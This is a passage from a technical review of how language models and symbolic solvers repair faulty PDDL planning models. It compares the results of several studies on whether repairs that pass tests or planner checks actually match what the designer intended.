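or in words, the probability that the updated model is M′, given the old model M and the use case U, which is the purpose of the edit. The best repair is the sound one with the highest likelihood. For the traveller, M has no route to C and the purpose is to make the journey possible. A model with a new bus from B to C should then be more likely than one with a bus from A straight to C.

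To estimate this probability, a language model needs information about which situations are common, what people would do about the problem, and how their response would change the planning model. Caglar and colleagues point out that it could have all this information and still combine it wrongly.

The researchers asked language models for the "most reasonable" edits and checked whether each answer was in a set of reasonable changes they had chosen beforehand, treating all changes in the set as equally likely. The scores therefore show how often a model avoided repairs that the researchers considered unreasonable. They do not measure how likely each repair is or whether the model could rank two reasonable ones.

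### A wrong model or a world that has to change

The formula includes the use case because the same edit can have two meanings. A repair might add a bus route from B to C, for example. If the bus already runs and the designer forgot to list it, the model is wrong and the repair should make it match the world. If there is no such bus, the model is correct and somebody would have to start the service.

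Which repairs are reasonable depends on whether the room itself has to change or the file describes it wrongly. In one of the study's domains, a chair or a wall may stand in a cleaning robot's way. If someone has to change the room, moving the chair is much more reasonable than removing the wall. But if the designer recorded a wall that isn't there, deleting it from the file is a good repair.

Correcting a wrong file can complete the repair. But if the world has to change, the edited file describes a room that does not exist yet, and the plan will fail unless somebody moves the chair. Bercher and colleagues discuss such changes as "environment design", as when a warehouse supervisor moves shelves that a robot cannot. Every edit must correspond to a change that somebody can make, so many of these methods start with a list of permitted changes. Without one, a repair system could record a nurse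 as on duty in an empty pharmacy.

Caglar and colleagues tested only cases where the world has to change, and allowed edits only to the initial state. Their standard prompt did not explain this and asked only for reasonable changes that would make the problem solvable. They report similar results when they asked for the changes easiest to make in the real world.

Unlike the barcode edit, a bad edit to the initial state does not carry over to the next task. The study therefore provides evidence about how well language models choose repairs, but it did not test whether bad choices accumulate.

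### Working alone, choosing and ranking

The researchers tested three arrangements:

- **Alone.** The language model reads the PDDL files and writes the edits. Nothing guarantees that they work.
- **Choosing.** A search program collects repairs that work, and the language model picks one. The result is always sound, but the search may run out of time before it finds anything.
- **Ranking.** The language model lists 20 missing facts, starting with the most reasonable, and a search program finds the cheapest combination that works. Each fact costs more than all the facts above it put together.

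They considered consulting the language model throughout the search as well, but ruled this out as too expensive.

The bartending domain shows why ranking repairs can help. A shaker contains both ingredients of a cocktail, a shot glass is empty, and the goal is to have the cocktail in the glass. The planner finds no plan because the initial state does not list the glass as clean. Adding that fact gives a two-step plan to shake the cocktail and pour it. Adding the fact that the glass already contains the cocktail also makes the task solvable. This second repair is sound but clearly unreasonable, because the goal is then true from the start and the planner returns an empty plan.

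In a sample response, the language model ranked the clean glass fourth and the ready-made cocktail 18th. If costs start at 1 and double with each place, the clean glass costs 8 and the ready-made cocktail 131,072, so the search chooses the clean glass. It also leaves out the three facts ranked higher, such as the shaker being clean, because they would add to the cost without making a plan possible.

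### What GPT-4 chose

The tests used four new domains and a standard logistics domain. The researchers started with solvable tasks and removed one to four facts from each initial state, so a reasonable repair always existed.

GPT-4 working alone produced sound repairs for 399 of the 564 unsolvable tasks, and 136 of those repairs were reasonable. A system that accepted any repair that worked would have accepted 263 unreasonable ones.

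GPT-4 did better when the researchers also gave it a plan and asked it to make that plan executable. It produced 493 sound repairs for 563 tasks, and 264 of those repairs were reasonable. Specifying the plan leaves fewer repairs to choose from. For instance, if the plan includes a bus from B to C, adding a bus from A to C cannot make the plan executable.

The table gives GPT-4's results on the unsolvable tasks. Each pair of numbers shows the sound repairs and how many of them were reasonable.

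| Domain | Tasks | Alone | Choosing | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 245 | 164, 66 | 245, 63 | 160, 27 |
| Cleaning robot | 100 | 36, 7 | 71, 9 | 18, 4 |
| Standard logistics | 69 | 65, 1 | 69, 0 | 65, 4 |
| Bartending | 61 | 57, 34 | 34, 4 | 17, 16 |
| Simplified logistics | 89 | 77, 28 | 45, 5 | 10, 5 |
| Sum of the rows | 564 | 399, 136 | 464, 81 | 270, 56 |

Caglar and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do better with a search program, but concluded that it did better alone. GPT-4 alone did produce the largest number of reasonable repairs. It is less clear whether it also produced the largest number of sound ones, because the paper reports totals of 198 and 78 for choosing among repairs, while its figures for individual domains add up to 464 and 81.

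In the travel domain, the search program found working repairs for every task, but GPT-4 picked a reasonable one only 26% of the time. Picking at random from the printed list of 20 would succeed 10% of the time, so if the other lists were similar, GPT-4 was better than chance but not good. Some lists may have contained no reasonable option. This could also explain GPT-4's low selection score in the bartending domain. There, declaring one drink ready takes a single edit, but the better repair, marking several glasses as clean, takes several, so a limited search might never reach it.

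The scores for standard logistics are hard to interpret because the paper defines reasonable changes for the four new domains but not for this one.

An earlier study, *Exploring the Limitations of using Large Language Models to Fix Planning Tasks* (Gragera and Pozanco, 2023), was much more negative. It tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on four standard domains. When Gragera and Pozanco removed facts from the initial state, ChatGPT made 10 of 20 tasks solvable. When they removed an effect from an action, it made 3 of 20 solvable. It invented predicates that the domain did not declare and sometimes deleted necessary facts, such as the locations of packages. Its explanations mostly did not match its changes. The prompt for initial states told it not to add the goal directly, but the study scored only whether the files were readable and a plan existed, so even the successful repairs may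 not have been reasonable.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher found that the best open-weight language models of 2026 recover a designer's original domain model far more accurately than a search algorithm does. The earlier conclusion that language models were not much help with repair was a fair reading of the results in 2023, but it is now out of date.

### Whether the likely repair is the intended one

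The case for choosing the most likely repair is that most designers want ordinary things. If the only information available is that a bartending task has no plan, a good guess is that the designer forgot to include a clean glass.

But a faithful repair has to suit the particular designer, who may not want what most designers want. Suppose 100 bars use the same file, and 90 would want the glass marked as clean. The other ten keep some glasses for guests with allergies and leave them off the clean list on purpose. A system that always makes the most likely repair is right for the 90 bars and always wrong for the other ten, however much it learns about what most bars do.

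Unusual designers may also need repairs more often, because extra restrictions leave the planner with fewer options. Suppose the planner finds no plan for 20% of orders at the ten bars with reserved glasses and 2% at the 90 ordinary bars. If each bar takes ten orders, the unusual bars produce 20 failures and the ordinary ones produce 18. Marking a glass as clean is then wrong in more than half of the cases that reach the repair system. A correct estimate of the likelihood would take into account that the planner had failed, but a language model's estimate based only on what bars usually do would not.

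There is some evidence that language models favour the usual version of a problem too strongly. When Gragera and Pozanco asked ChatGPT only to describe a damaged domain in English, it usually described the complete version. This helps if the omission was a mistake, but it would erase a deliberate departure from the standard version. More recent models have had related problems. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems and found that reasoning models often ignored the new conditions and followed the familiar solution. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions where an unstated physical constraint makes the usual answer wrong. For example, walking to a nearby place is normally sensible, but not if it is a car wash, because the car has to get there too. Models averaged 40% on these questions.

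Tests of repair can easily miss this weakness. Caglar and colleagues decided themselves which changes were reasonable, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out a domain with deliberately misleading names because it would not test whether a language model can use the meanings of names. That was sensible for their purpose, but their results provide little evidence about designers who use words in unusual ways.

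One alternative is to compare a model with what its designer actually wrote. Oswald, Oblinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, built on the idea of searching through possible models, but scored each generated domain against a reference model that the language model never saw. If P is a sample of plans from the reference model and P′ a sample from the generated one, the score for a task is

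½ · (share of P that works in the generated model + share of P′ that works in the reference model)

A low first share suggests that the generated model is too strict, and a low second share suggests that it permits plans the designer would not, as the barcode edit did. This score works equally well for unusual designers, but it requires someone to have already written the correct model, which would make the repair unnecessary.

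A better practical option is to tell the language model more about the designer. Caglar and colleagues considered this difficult, partly because the version of GPT-4 they used could read only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Current models can read far more, including the designer's notes and the repairs the designer has accepted or rejected. The test with reversed Lunar New Year customs also suggests that frontier models will follow an unusual rule if someone states it. The allergy glasses are a problem mainly because the file contains no explanation of why they are missing from the list.

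If nobody has written the reason down, the system has to ask the designer. If it returns only the most likely repair, the designer can't see how close the decision was, since a repair with a probability of 0.4 wins whether the runner-up has 0.35 or 0.01. The system could instead show the leading candidates whenever they are close and would lead to different plans. Current agents don't reliably ask by themselves. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark, includes tasks that require information only the user has, and 29.5% of attempts at them ended without any reply from the user. Explicit instructions may help, because when the benchmark included rules about when to ask and when to proceed, GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of them.

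## Recovering the designer's model from deliberately damaged domains

Caglar and colleagues had to judge which repairs were reasonable. Researchers can avoid that judgment by damaging a finished domain model and checking whether a repair system undoes the damage. The original serves as the reference, so each edit is either right or wrong. Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind for their repair tool, which uses no language model. In August 2026, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher used the benchmark to compare that tool with recent language models.

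### Damage and test plans

Lin and colleagues took standard planning domains and loosened a random 20% of the actions in each, by deleting a precondition, adding a positive effect or removing a negative one. They then picked 20% of the actions again and gave each an error of the opposite kind, so some actions ended up with more than one error.

Next, they had a planner find positive plans, which work only in the original domain, and negative plans, which work only in the damaged one. For each negative plan, the benchmark also gives the step at which it should fail. Having this information is realistic for a robot, because if it cannot pick up a cup, its log shows which action failed.

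A repair solves the problem if every positive plan reaches its goal and every negative plan first fails at its stated step. Fifteen damaged domains had plans of both kinds and used only features the tool supports.

### Choosing the smallest repair

Suppose in a simplified hospital model, a nurse or a pharmacist can verify medicine, the robot may carry only verified medicine, and the goal is to deliver it. The damage deletes "verified" from the effects of both nurse-verify and pharmacist-verify. Two positive plans, one for each verifier, now fail at their second step, when the robot carries the medicine.

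The tool of Lin and colleagues works as follows:

1. It runs the test plans and, for each failure, lists the edits that could fix it. For the nurse's plan, carry could stop requiring verified medicine (edit A), or nurse-verify could make the medicine verified (edit B). For the pharmacist's plan, the options are A and the matching change to pharmacist-verify (edit C).
2. It chooses a smallest set of edits that includes at least one from each list. Here that set is A alone.
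3. It applies the edits and runs the tests again. If any test fails, it makes new lists and chooses again. Here both plans work, so it stops.

Restoring the designer's model requires edits B and C, but A alone fixes both failures. The tool therefore makes the tests pass by dropping the rule that medicine must be verified. If the nurse's plan had been the only test, A and B would have tied, and the tool would have picked one arbitrarily. Adding a second correct test made the outcome worse because it broke the tie in favor of A.

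A negative plan can prevent this. Suppose the designer also says that carrying the medicine without any check must fail at the first step. Edit A makes this plan work, so the tool records that any repair containing A must also contain an edit that blocks carry at the start. In the damaged model, the checks change nothing, so any single edit that blocks carry at the start also blocks it in both positive plans. B and C are the only pair of edits that passes all three tests, and together they restore the designer's model.

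*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) describes an earlier version of the tool that uses only positive plans, and explains why it looks for the smallest repair. Without that rule, a tool could always make a plan work by removing the preconditions of every action in it and adding the whole goal to the effects of the last one. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot minimise the number of edits for much the same reason. The rule excludes such absurd repairs, but edit A shows that a smaller repair is not necessarily closer to what the designer meant.

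Finding a smallest repair is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed repair by running the test plans, but the known exact methods for finding a smallest one can take exponential time in the worst case. In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher (2021) proved NP-completeness for most of the kinds of model change they considered for making a given plan work, though some cases were easy. Lin and colleagues extended the result to problems with only negative plans. In practice, their tool repaired almost every domain in the benchmark within 100 seconds. Repairing an unsolvable task with no plan as a guide is harder still. Bercher and colleagues note that this is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in a class that includes all of NP.

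### How much of the damage the tests reveal

Two measures compare a repair with the reference model. Let R be the edits in the repair and G the edits that would undo the damage. Then

precision = |R ∩ G| / |R|

recall = |R ∩ G| / |G|

Precision is the share of a repair's edits that are correct, and recall is the share of the damage that the repair undoes. If undoing the damage takes five edits and a repair makes four, three of them correct, the repair's precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6.

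The tool can pass every test and still leave most of the damage unrepaired. In Tidybot, one of the 15 domains, its precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.17. Every edit it made was correct and all 14 test plans came out right, but about five-sixths of the errors remained because none of the plans depended on them.

Negative plans are essential for finding errors that make a model too permissive. In one handmade test, Lin and colleagues removed the requirement that a block be clear from the preconditions of three actions in Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain. Every correct plan still worked, so the 2023 version of the tool found nothing to repair. With negative plans, the new version restored all three preconditions. It also repaired all the damage in two other handmade domains, where the errors let the robot pick something up while its hand was full.

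These errors are the most relevant to silent objective drift. A model that is too loose still allows everything the designer wanted, so somebody has to notice a bad plan and record it. The benchmark gets its negative plans by comparing the damaged model with the original, but in practice a designer does not have that original.

A list of bad plans is also finite. Sheng and Bercher (2026) point out in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* that no finite list can express a rule such as "whenever action a occurs, action b eventually follows", because it applies to infinitely many plans. They propose stating such rules as patterns that every plan must match. In the hospital, a pattern could require nurse-verify to come before carry. This would rule out the earlier repair that let a barcode scan count as verification, because the pattern names the nurse's action instead of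 the fact "verified". Checking it takes more computation, since repair under rules about every plan is PSPACE-complete. The paper is theoretical and includes no implementation.

### Language models on the same benchmark

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested 14 open-weight language models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. They used 12 of the 15 domains, leaving out older versions of two domains and one domain with misleading names. Each language model repaired each domain once under each setting.

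The researchers used two prompts. One gave the language model only the damaged domain and told it to work out from the names what each action was supposed to do, then propose and justify edits. The other also included the positive and negative plans. If a model gave no readable answer after three retries, they scored it as making no edits.

They combined precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is high only if both are high:

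F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also reported the test pass rate, the share of positive and negative plans that the repaired domain handles correctly. The table shows averages over the 12 domains for the symbolic tool and the two strongest language models. "More reasoning" means that the researchers raised a model's reasoning setting above its default.

| Method | Test plans in prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pass rate |
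|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic tool | (always uses them) | .69 | .41 | .49 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.2 | no | .90 | .82 | .85 | .85 |
| GLM 5.2, more reasoning | no | .93 | .83 | .87 | .82 |
| GLM 5.2, more reasoning | yes | .94 | .76 | .82 | .85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, more reasoning | no | .61 | .89 | .69 | .65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, more reasoning | yes | .85 | .83 | .82 | .92 |

GLM 5.2 found 83% of the damage by reading only the domain file, twice the recall of the symbolic tool, which had all the test plans. The language model can flag an action that looks wrong even if no test plan uses it, while the symbolic tool makes only the edits that a failing test requires. Language models have also improved quickly at this. At default settings without test plans, the best model released in 2025 had an F1 of .53, and the best from 2026 had .85.

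The symbolic tool passed every test but had an F1 of .49, so passing the tests does not establish what the designer meant. In an extreme example, Phi-4, a small model from 2024, passed 7% of the tests with an F1 of 0 when its prompt included the test plans.

A repair can also be close to the intended model and still fail almost every test. In Thoughtful, a domain based on a solitaire card game, GLM 5.2's best setting passed only one of the domain's 17 test plans, a rate of .06. Fifteen of the 17 are positive plans, which average 135 actions. A single wrong precondition left on a common action could block all 15, even if the language model had fixed everything else.

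DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored .06 on Thoughtful with the test plans in its prompt, in the setting that gave the best average pass rate, .92. To reach that average, it must have passed more than 99% of the tests, on average, in the other 11 domains. But its F1 was .82, so in at least some of those 11 domains it passed almost all the tests with a domain model that differed from the designer's.

The pass rate also counts positive and negative plans equally, although they detect different errors. In the logistics domain, 28 of the 30 test plans are positive. A repair could allow both plans the designer wanted to block and still pass 93% of the tests.

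### Why the tests did not help more

The best F1 fell from .87 to .82 when the prompt included the test plans, even though they gave the language model more evidence. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning about many long plans at once is difficult and can fill a model's context window. With the longer prompt, some models ran out of room or gave unreadable answers, which score zero.

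Another possible reason is that a language model given failing tests concentrates on fixing those and overlooks more of the damage they do not reveal, a weakness the symbolic tool shares. In the table, adding the test plans with more reasoning left GLM 5.2's precision about the same (.93 and .94) but lowered its recall from .83 to .76. At default settings, its recall fell from .82 to .70.

DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved differently. With more reasoning but no tests, it undid 89% of the damage, the highest recall in the study, but nearly four in ten of its edits were wrong. Adding test plans raised its precision from .61 to .85, perhaps by letting it reject plausible edits that broke a correct plan.

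Small differences in these scores mean little. With 12 domains and one run each, passing every test in a single domain instead of failing them all changes the average pass rate by .08. Scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o's F1 was .46 in the researchers' 2025 study, which used a longer prompt with an example, and .38 with the shorter one. The study did not include closed models newer than GPT-4o, which would probably score higher.

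### Names, memory and random errors

The language models' advantage depends on meaningful names. The symbolic tool ignores names, and it repaired Mprime, the domain with misleading names, with precision and recall of 1.00. A designer who uses words in an unusual way might therefore get a better repair from the symbolic tool.

The language models may also have been trained on the answers, since the benchmark and the competition domains behind it are public. A model could therefore be reproducing the original file instead of finding what is wrong with the damaged one. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher acknowledge this and call for tests on unpublished domains.

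Even partial memory of the standard domain could raise the scores, because every departure from it in this benchmark is an error. The benchmark contains no deliberate departures, such as a bar's rule reserving certain glasses for guests with allergies, so it cannot show whether a high-scoring model would leave such a rule unchanged.

Random damage also differs from the mistakes that designers make. A randomly added precondition is often nonsense that a careful reader would notice, while a real omission usually seemed fine to the designer. The benchmark damages only preconditions and effects, so it has no case like the rowing boat, where the model lacks a predicate for oars. It also leaves all the other actions in the domain intact, which gives a language model many correct examples to compare with.

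The scoring can be too strict, since it counts adding a precondition that is always true as an error, though the designer would probably not mind. F1 also gives all errors the same weight. In the hospital example, leaving the damage to pharmacist-verify unrepaired makes some deliveries wait for the nurse, while removing the verification requirement from carry lets the robot deliver unchecked medicine.

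Lin and colleagues raised a more basic objection to such scores in their 2023 paper. In its tests, about three-quarters of the edits in the tool's repairs corrected an error, but they declined to treat this as a measure of quality because they could calculate it only by having put the errors in themselves. Real designers do not know what their errors are, so they can say whether they prefer a repair but not whether it is correct. The tool was meant to suggest edits to a designer, who would reject implausible ones and run it again. In an automated system where nobody reviews the edits, the arbitrary choice between two equally small repairs becomes final.

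### Combining a language model with a solver

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose a hybrid in which a language model ranks or filters the possible edits and a symbolic method ensures that the final repair passes every test. They suggested the idea in 2025 and still described building it as future work in August 2026.

One way to do this is to turn the ranking into penalties, as Caglar and colleagues did, and have the solver choose the set of edits with the lowest total penalty instead of the smallest set. In the hospital example, a language model might find it quite plausible that nurse-verify and pharmacist-verify should each make medicine verified, and give edits B and C a penalty of 1 each. It might find it implausible that carry should not require verification, and give edit A a penalty of 10. The solver would then choose B and C, with a total penalty of 2, even without the negative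 plan. If the language model got the penalties wrong, the solver would still guarantee that the tests passed, but it could choose A.

Caglar and colleagues found that this combination did worse than GPT-4 alone on unsolvable tasks, but their version had no test plans to narrow the search. Current language models are also much better at predicting which edits are plausible, so the combination has a better chance now.

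The system would still have the problem that the symbolic tool had in Tidybot. A solver that looks for the smallest repair makes only the edits needed to pass the tests, so it would leave damage that no test reveals, even if the language model had noticed it. The system could also accept the language model's other edits as long as the tests still pass. That would probably raise recall, but passing the tests would be no evidence that the extra edits were right, so a person would need to review them.

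### Missing steps in hierarchical models

In *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, Lutalo and Bercher (2026) removed the influence of names altogether. They worked on hierarchical planning, in which the designer also writes methods that break large tasks into smaller ones. A plan is valid only if the methods can produce it. For example, a method might break "deliver" into "prepare" (fetching the medicine) and "transport" (carrying it).

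In the benchmark Lutalo and Bercher used, some methods are missing actions. A repair system gets the damaged methods and one plan that ought to work, and must insert actions into the methods until they can produce the plan. Lutalo and Bercher replaced every name with a number or a code such as "A14" and removed methods that could not contribute to the plan. They then asked a language model to repair the methods with as few insertions as possible, and used a parser to check that the repaired methods could produce the plan.

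OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, solved 145 of the 156 problems. A symbolic method that guarantees the smallest repair solved 57 within 20 minutes, and a faster one without that guarantee solved 76. In 42 of the 57 problems where the smallest repair was known, o4-mini found a repair of that size. It failed more often on plans longer than about 40 steps, which is consistent with the trouble language models had with Thoughtful's much longer plans.

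Because the names were hidden, o4-mini could not recite a familiar domain or rely on what words usually mean. Language models can therefore do at least some of the combinatorial work that researchers usually leave to solvers. The parser caught every repair that did not produce the plan, so a system built this way would not accept an unsound repair.

A successful repair may still not be what the designer intended, because Lutalo and Bercher require only that the methods can produce the plan. Suppose the designer's plan is to fetch the medicine, have a nurse verify it and then carry it, but the nurse's check is missing from the methods. A single insertion, either at the end of "prepare" or at the start of "transport", makes the plan valid. But if the hospital also uses "transport" for linen, the second repair will have a nurse verify the linen too. A person, or a language model that could read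 the names, would see the problem, but when the tasks are called A3 and A7, the two repairs look equally good.

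## Repair loops that stop when the planner accepts the model

Lutalo and Bercher used a parser to check each finished repair. Many systems instead run the checks in a loop. A language model writes or edits a planning model, a planner and other programs test it, and the language model uses any error messages to try again. The loop ends as soon as the tests pass, much as LASP stops when the robot reaches its goal.

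A typical prompt, from *PDDLCoder* (2026), tells the language model that it is an expert at fixing unsolvable PDDL files and asks it to change either the domain model or the problem file. This assumes that a missing plan means a faulty file, but in the hospital example the plan was missing because the nurse was off duty.

### Acceptance and exact matches

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured how often a model that passes the tests is also correct. In their study, the domain model is fixed and correct, and the language model writes only the problem file. The results therefore do not show what happens when a loop edits actions, but they are still relevant to repair loops in general, because such a loop tests, revises and stops in the same way. The problem file also contains the goal, so a mistake in it can change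 the objective directly, though only for that task.

The loop works as follows:

1. A language model writes a problem file from an English description of the task and the domain model.
2. One program checks that the file is readable, and another checks that it uses only declared objects, predicates and types.
3. A planner searches for a plan, and VAL checks any plan it finds.
4. In a separate call, a language model acts as a critic and judges whether the file agrees with the English description.
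5. If every check succeeds, the loop accepts the file. Otherwise, the language model gets its old draft back with the error messages. It has three attempts in total, and the loop also ends if a new draft is identical to the last one.

The critic is the only check that compares the file with the request. The others establish that the file is well formed and has a plan.

The researchers then compared each final file with a reference version that the loop had not used. Object names could differ, but the initial facts, the goal and any quantity to minimise had to match exactly. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which also served as the critic. Planetarium and AutoPlanBench are benchmarks of standard planning tasks described in English. Each row covers 56 to 60 tasks, and "example" means that the prompt included a solved task from the same domain.

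| Tasks | Example | Accepted, first draft → final | Exact match, first draft → final | Accepted but no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | no | .333 → .500 | .183 → .200 | .300 |
| Planetarium | yes | .517 → .583 | .400 → .417 | .200 |
| AutoPlanBench: blocks, gripper, floor tiles | no | .649 → .772 | .842 → .842 | .123 |
| AutoPlanBench: blocks, gripper, floor tiles | yes | .661 → .750 | .714 → .714 | .196 |
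| AutoPlanBench: depot, logistics, satellite | no | .400 → .417 | .667 → .567 | .033 |
| AutoPlanBench: depot, logistics, satellite | yes | .483 → .483 | .717 → .650 | .017 |
| Numeric and temporal tasks | no | .350 → .500 | .000 → .000 | .500 |
| Numeric and temporal tasks | yes | .567 → .733 | .034 → .067 | .667 |

Repair increased acceptance in seven of the eight rows, but it rarely brought the files closer to the reference. On the numeric and temporal tasks, which involve quantities such as energy or the duration of actions, the planner accepted 44 of 60 files from the loop with an example, and 40 of those did not match the reference.

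On the depot, logistics and satellite tasks without an example, repair made the files worse by this measure. Accepted files rose from 24 to 25, while exact matches fell from 40 to 34. Since 40 first drafts matched the reference and the loop accepted only 24, it must have sent at least 16 correct files back for repair.

One of the critic's mistakes suggests how this can do damage. In a depot task, the generated file correctly recorded that crate 0 was on crate 2 and that crate 0 was "clear", meaning that nothing was on top of it. The critic reported that these two facts contradicted each other. A language model that followed this advice would delete a true fact. The critic probably did not cause every unnecessary repair, because the planner also failed to find a plan for a third of the final files.

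False alarms like this would be more serious in a loop that edits a domain model, where an unnecessary edit can carry over to later tasks.

### Why a failed match may be harmless

A file can describe the right task and still fail the exact comparison. Suppose there are three blocks and the goal is A on B and B on C. C must then be on the table, so adding that fact to the goal doesn't change the task, but the file no longer matches.

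For the blocks, gripper and floor-tile domains, Rosa and colleagues could also use a more lenient test, semantic equivalence, which fills in such implied goal facts before comparing the files. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the Planetarium files without an example, all 60 were semantically equivalent to the reference but only 46 matched it exactly, so the 14 mismatches were harmless.

GPT-4.1-mini's mismatches on the same tasks were mostly real errors. Without an example, the loop accepted 30 of the model's 60 files, but only 16 were semantically equivalent to the reference, so at least 14 accepted files described a different task. With an example, the loop accepted 35 files and 25 were equivalent, so at least 10 accepted files described a different task.

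The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In each pair of numbers, the first is the share of final files that the loop accepted, and the second is the share that matched exactly.

| Tasks | Example | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | no | 1.000, .814 | 1.000, .767 |
| Planetarium | yes | .983, .914 | 1.000, .967 |
| AutoPlanBench: blocks, gripper, floor tiles | no | .983, .983 | .983, 1.000 |
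| AutoPlanBench: blocks, gripper, floor tiles | yes | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| AutoPlanBench: depot, logistics, satellite | no | 1.000, .667 | .932, .610 |
| AutoPlanBench: depot, logistics, satellite | yes | 1.000, .983 | 1.000, .667 |
| Numeric and temporal tasks | no | .983, .067 | .933, .250 |
| Numeric and temporal tasks | yes | .967, .133 | 1.000, .217 |

Where the researchers could test for semantic equivalence, the stronger models almost always passed. Their lowest score was GPT-5.5's .932 on Planetarium without an example. In that run, the loop accepted all 59 files, including four that were not equivalent to the reference.

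The other mismatches are harder to interpret. On the depot, logistics and satellite tasks, adding one example raised GPT-5.5's exact-match rate from .667 to .983. A single solved task contains no facts about the next one, so GPT-5.5 had probably understood most of the descriptions already and learned the benchmark's conventions from the example. But the same example hardly helped Opus 4.7.

On the numeric and temporal tasks, both models passed nearly every check but matched the reference at most a quarter of the time. No equivalence test exists for these tasks, so nobody knows how many of the mismatches are harmless. Rosa and colleagues list missing objectives and incomplete starting quantities among the typical errors, and these are clearly not harmless.

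### How reliable the critic was

To test the critic, the researchers chose 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's outputs that covered different kinds of cases and judged for themselves whether each file was faithful to the English description.

| | Researchers: faithful | Researchers: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with them in 13 of the 24 cases, whereas a critic that accepted everything would have agreed in 17. The sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to give a general error rate, and it provides no evidence that this critic could tell faithful files from unfaithful ones.

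One of the three wrongly accepted files omitted part of the objective. The description asked a planetary rover to collect a soil sample, send back the data and minimise the number of times it recharged. The generated file had the right goal and a counter for recharges, but it lacked this line:

```
(:metric minimize (recharges))
```

Without the missing line, the planner can return a plan with unnecessary recharges. The loop never tried to restore the line because the file was readable, the plan was valid and the critic reported no problem.

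The critic's instructions may contribute to such mistakes. They tell it to accept a file that passes all the automatic checks unless it finds a specific contradiction or omission. This should reduce false alarms, but it also makes the critic defer to the checks it is supposed to supplement. Using the same language model as writer and critic adds another risk, because it may misread the description the same way both times.

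Stronger critics are presumably better, but Rosa and colleagues audited only GPT-4.1-mini. In GPT-5.5's Planetarium run without an example, the critic approved every final file, including the four that were not equivalent to the reference.

Training a critic for the job may work better than prompting one. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* describes a judge trained to predict whether a planner will solve a generated model. Given one faithful and one unfaithful model, both already solved by a planner, the judge scored the faithful one higher about 89% of the time, even though its training data contained no labels for faithfulness. The paper suggests that the judge picks up on the structural quality of a model. But it was trained and tested on the same four standard domains, so it might do worse on a designer's own domain.

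### Asking for minimal edits

A common precaution is to tell the language model to change as little as possible. In their repair prompt, Rosa and colleagues told the model to make the smallest set of changes that satisfied the feedback, to leave correct parts of the draft alone, and to follow the English description if the feedback conflicted with it. Exact matches still fell on the depot, logistics and satellite tasks.

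Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, also ask for minimal edits that preserve the meaning of the task. Their loop repairs problem files for up to five rounds and stops once a file has a plan. They tested it on four open-weight models that they had fine-tuned to write such files. The loop raised the share of readable files with a plan by 0.6 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Similarity to the reference, measured by overlap in facts, changed by −0.4 to +2.3 points. For Qwen3-8B, the share with a plan rose from 77.2% to 78.9%, while similarity fell from 81.2% to 80.8%.

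These small changes suggest that the edits did little harm, but the test favoured the method. Every task came from a collection that a planner had already solved, so a draft without a plan had to contain an error, unless the search ran out of time. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery task has no plan because the draft omits a connection between two locations, and the loop restores it with a minimal edit. If the English description had never mentioned that connection, adding it would have been an equally small edit and would also have made the task solvable, like the invented bus services in the study by Caglar and colleagues.

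An instruction to make minimal edits therefore protects the parts of a model that the feedback does not concern, but it gives much less guidance about which small edit to choose. In the hospital model with two damaged verification actions, the smallest repair was to drop the rule that medicine must be verified.

### Two loops that revise the domain model

Oswald and colleagues used their reference model both to score the generated domain models and to supply the evidence for their repair loop. The language model first writes a domain model from English descriptions of the domain's actions. The loop then gives the language model one or both of two kinds of feedback.

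The first kind uses plans that work in the reference model. VAL runs them in the generated model. If a plan fails, the language model receives it with VAL's description of the failure. Like the positive plans in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, these plans can reveal only that a model is too strict.

The second kind uses landmarks. A landmark here is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan for a task. The researchers compute landmarks from the reference model and generate plans with the new one. If a plan contains none of the actions in a landmark, they tell the language model which actions were missing. This check can reveal that the new model is too permissive. In the original hospital model, for example, nurse-verify is a landmark by itself, so the check would flag a plan that relies on a barcode scan instead.

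The loop stops when no feedback remains, or after 15 steps. Some versions pick a piece of feedback at random, while others search by trying several pieces and continuing from the domain model in which the fewest reference plans fail. The table shows results for GPT-5-mini on eight domains, with 20 runs for each. The score is the average share of sampled plans from each domain model that also work in the other.

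| Feedback | Average score | Runs with a perfect score (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17 |
| Plans, chosen at random | 64% | 31 |
| Plans, with search | 68% | 28 |
| Landmarks, chosen at random | 71% | 35 |
| Landmarks, with search | 72% | 27 |
| Both, chosen at random | 67% | 32 |
| Both, with search | 71% | 34 |

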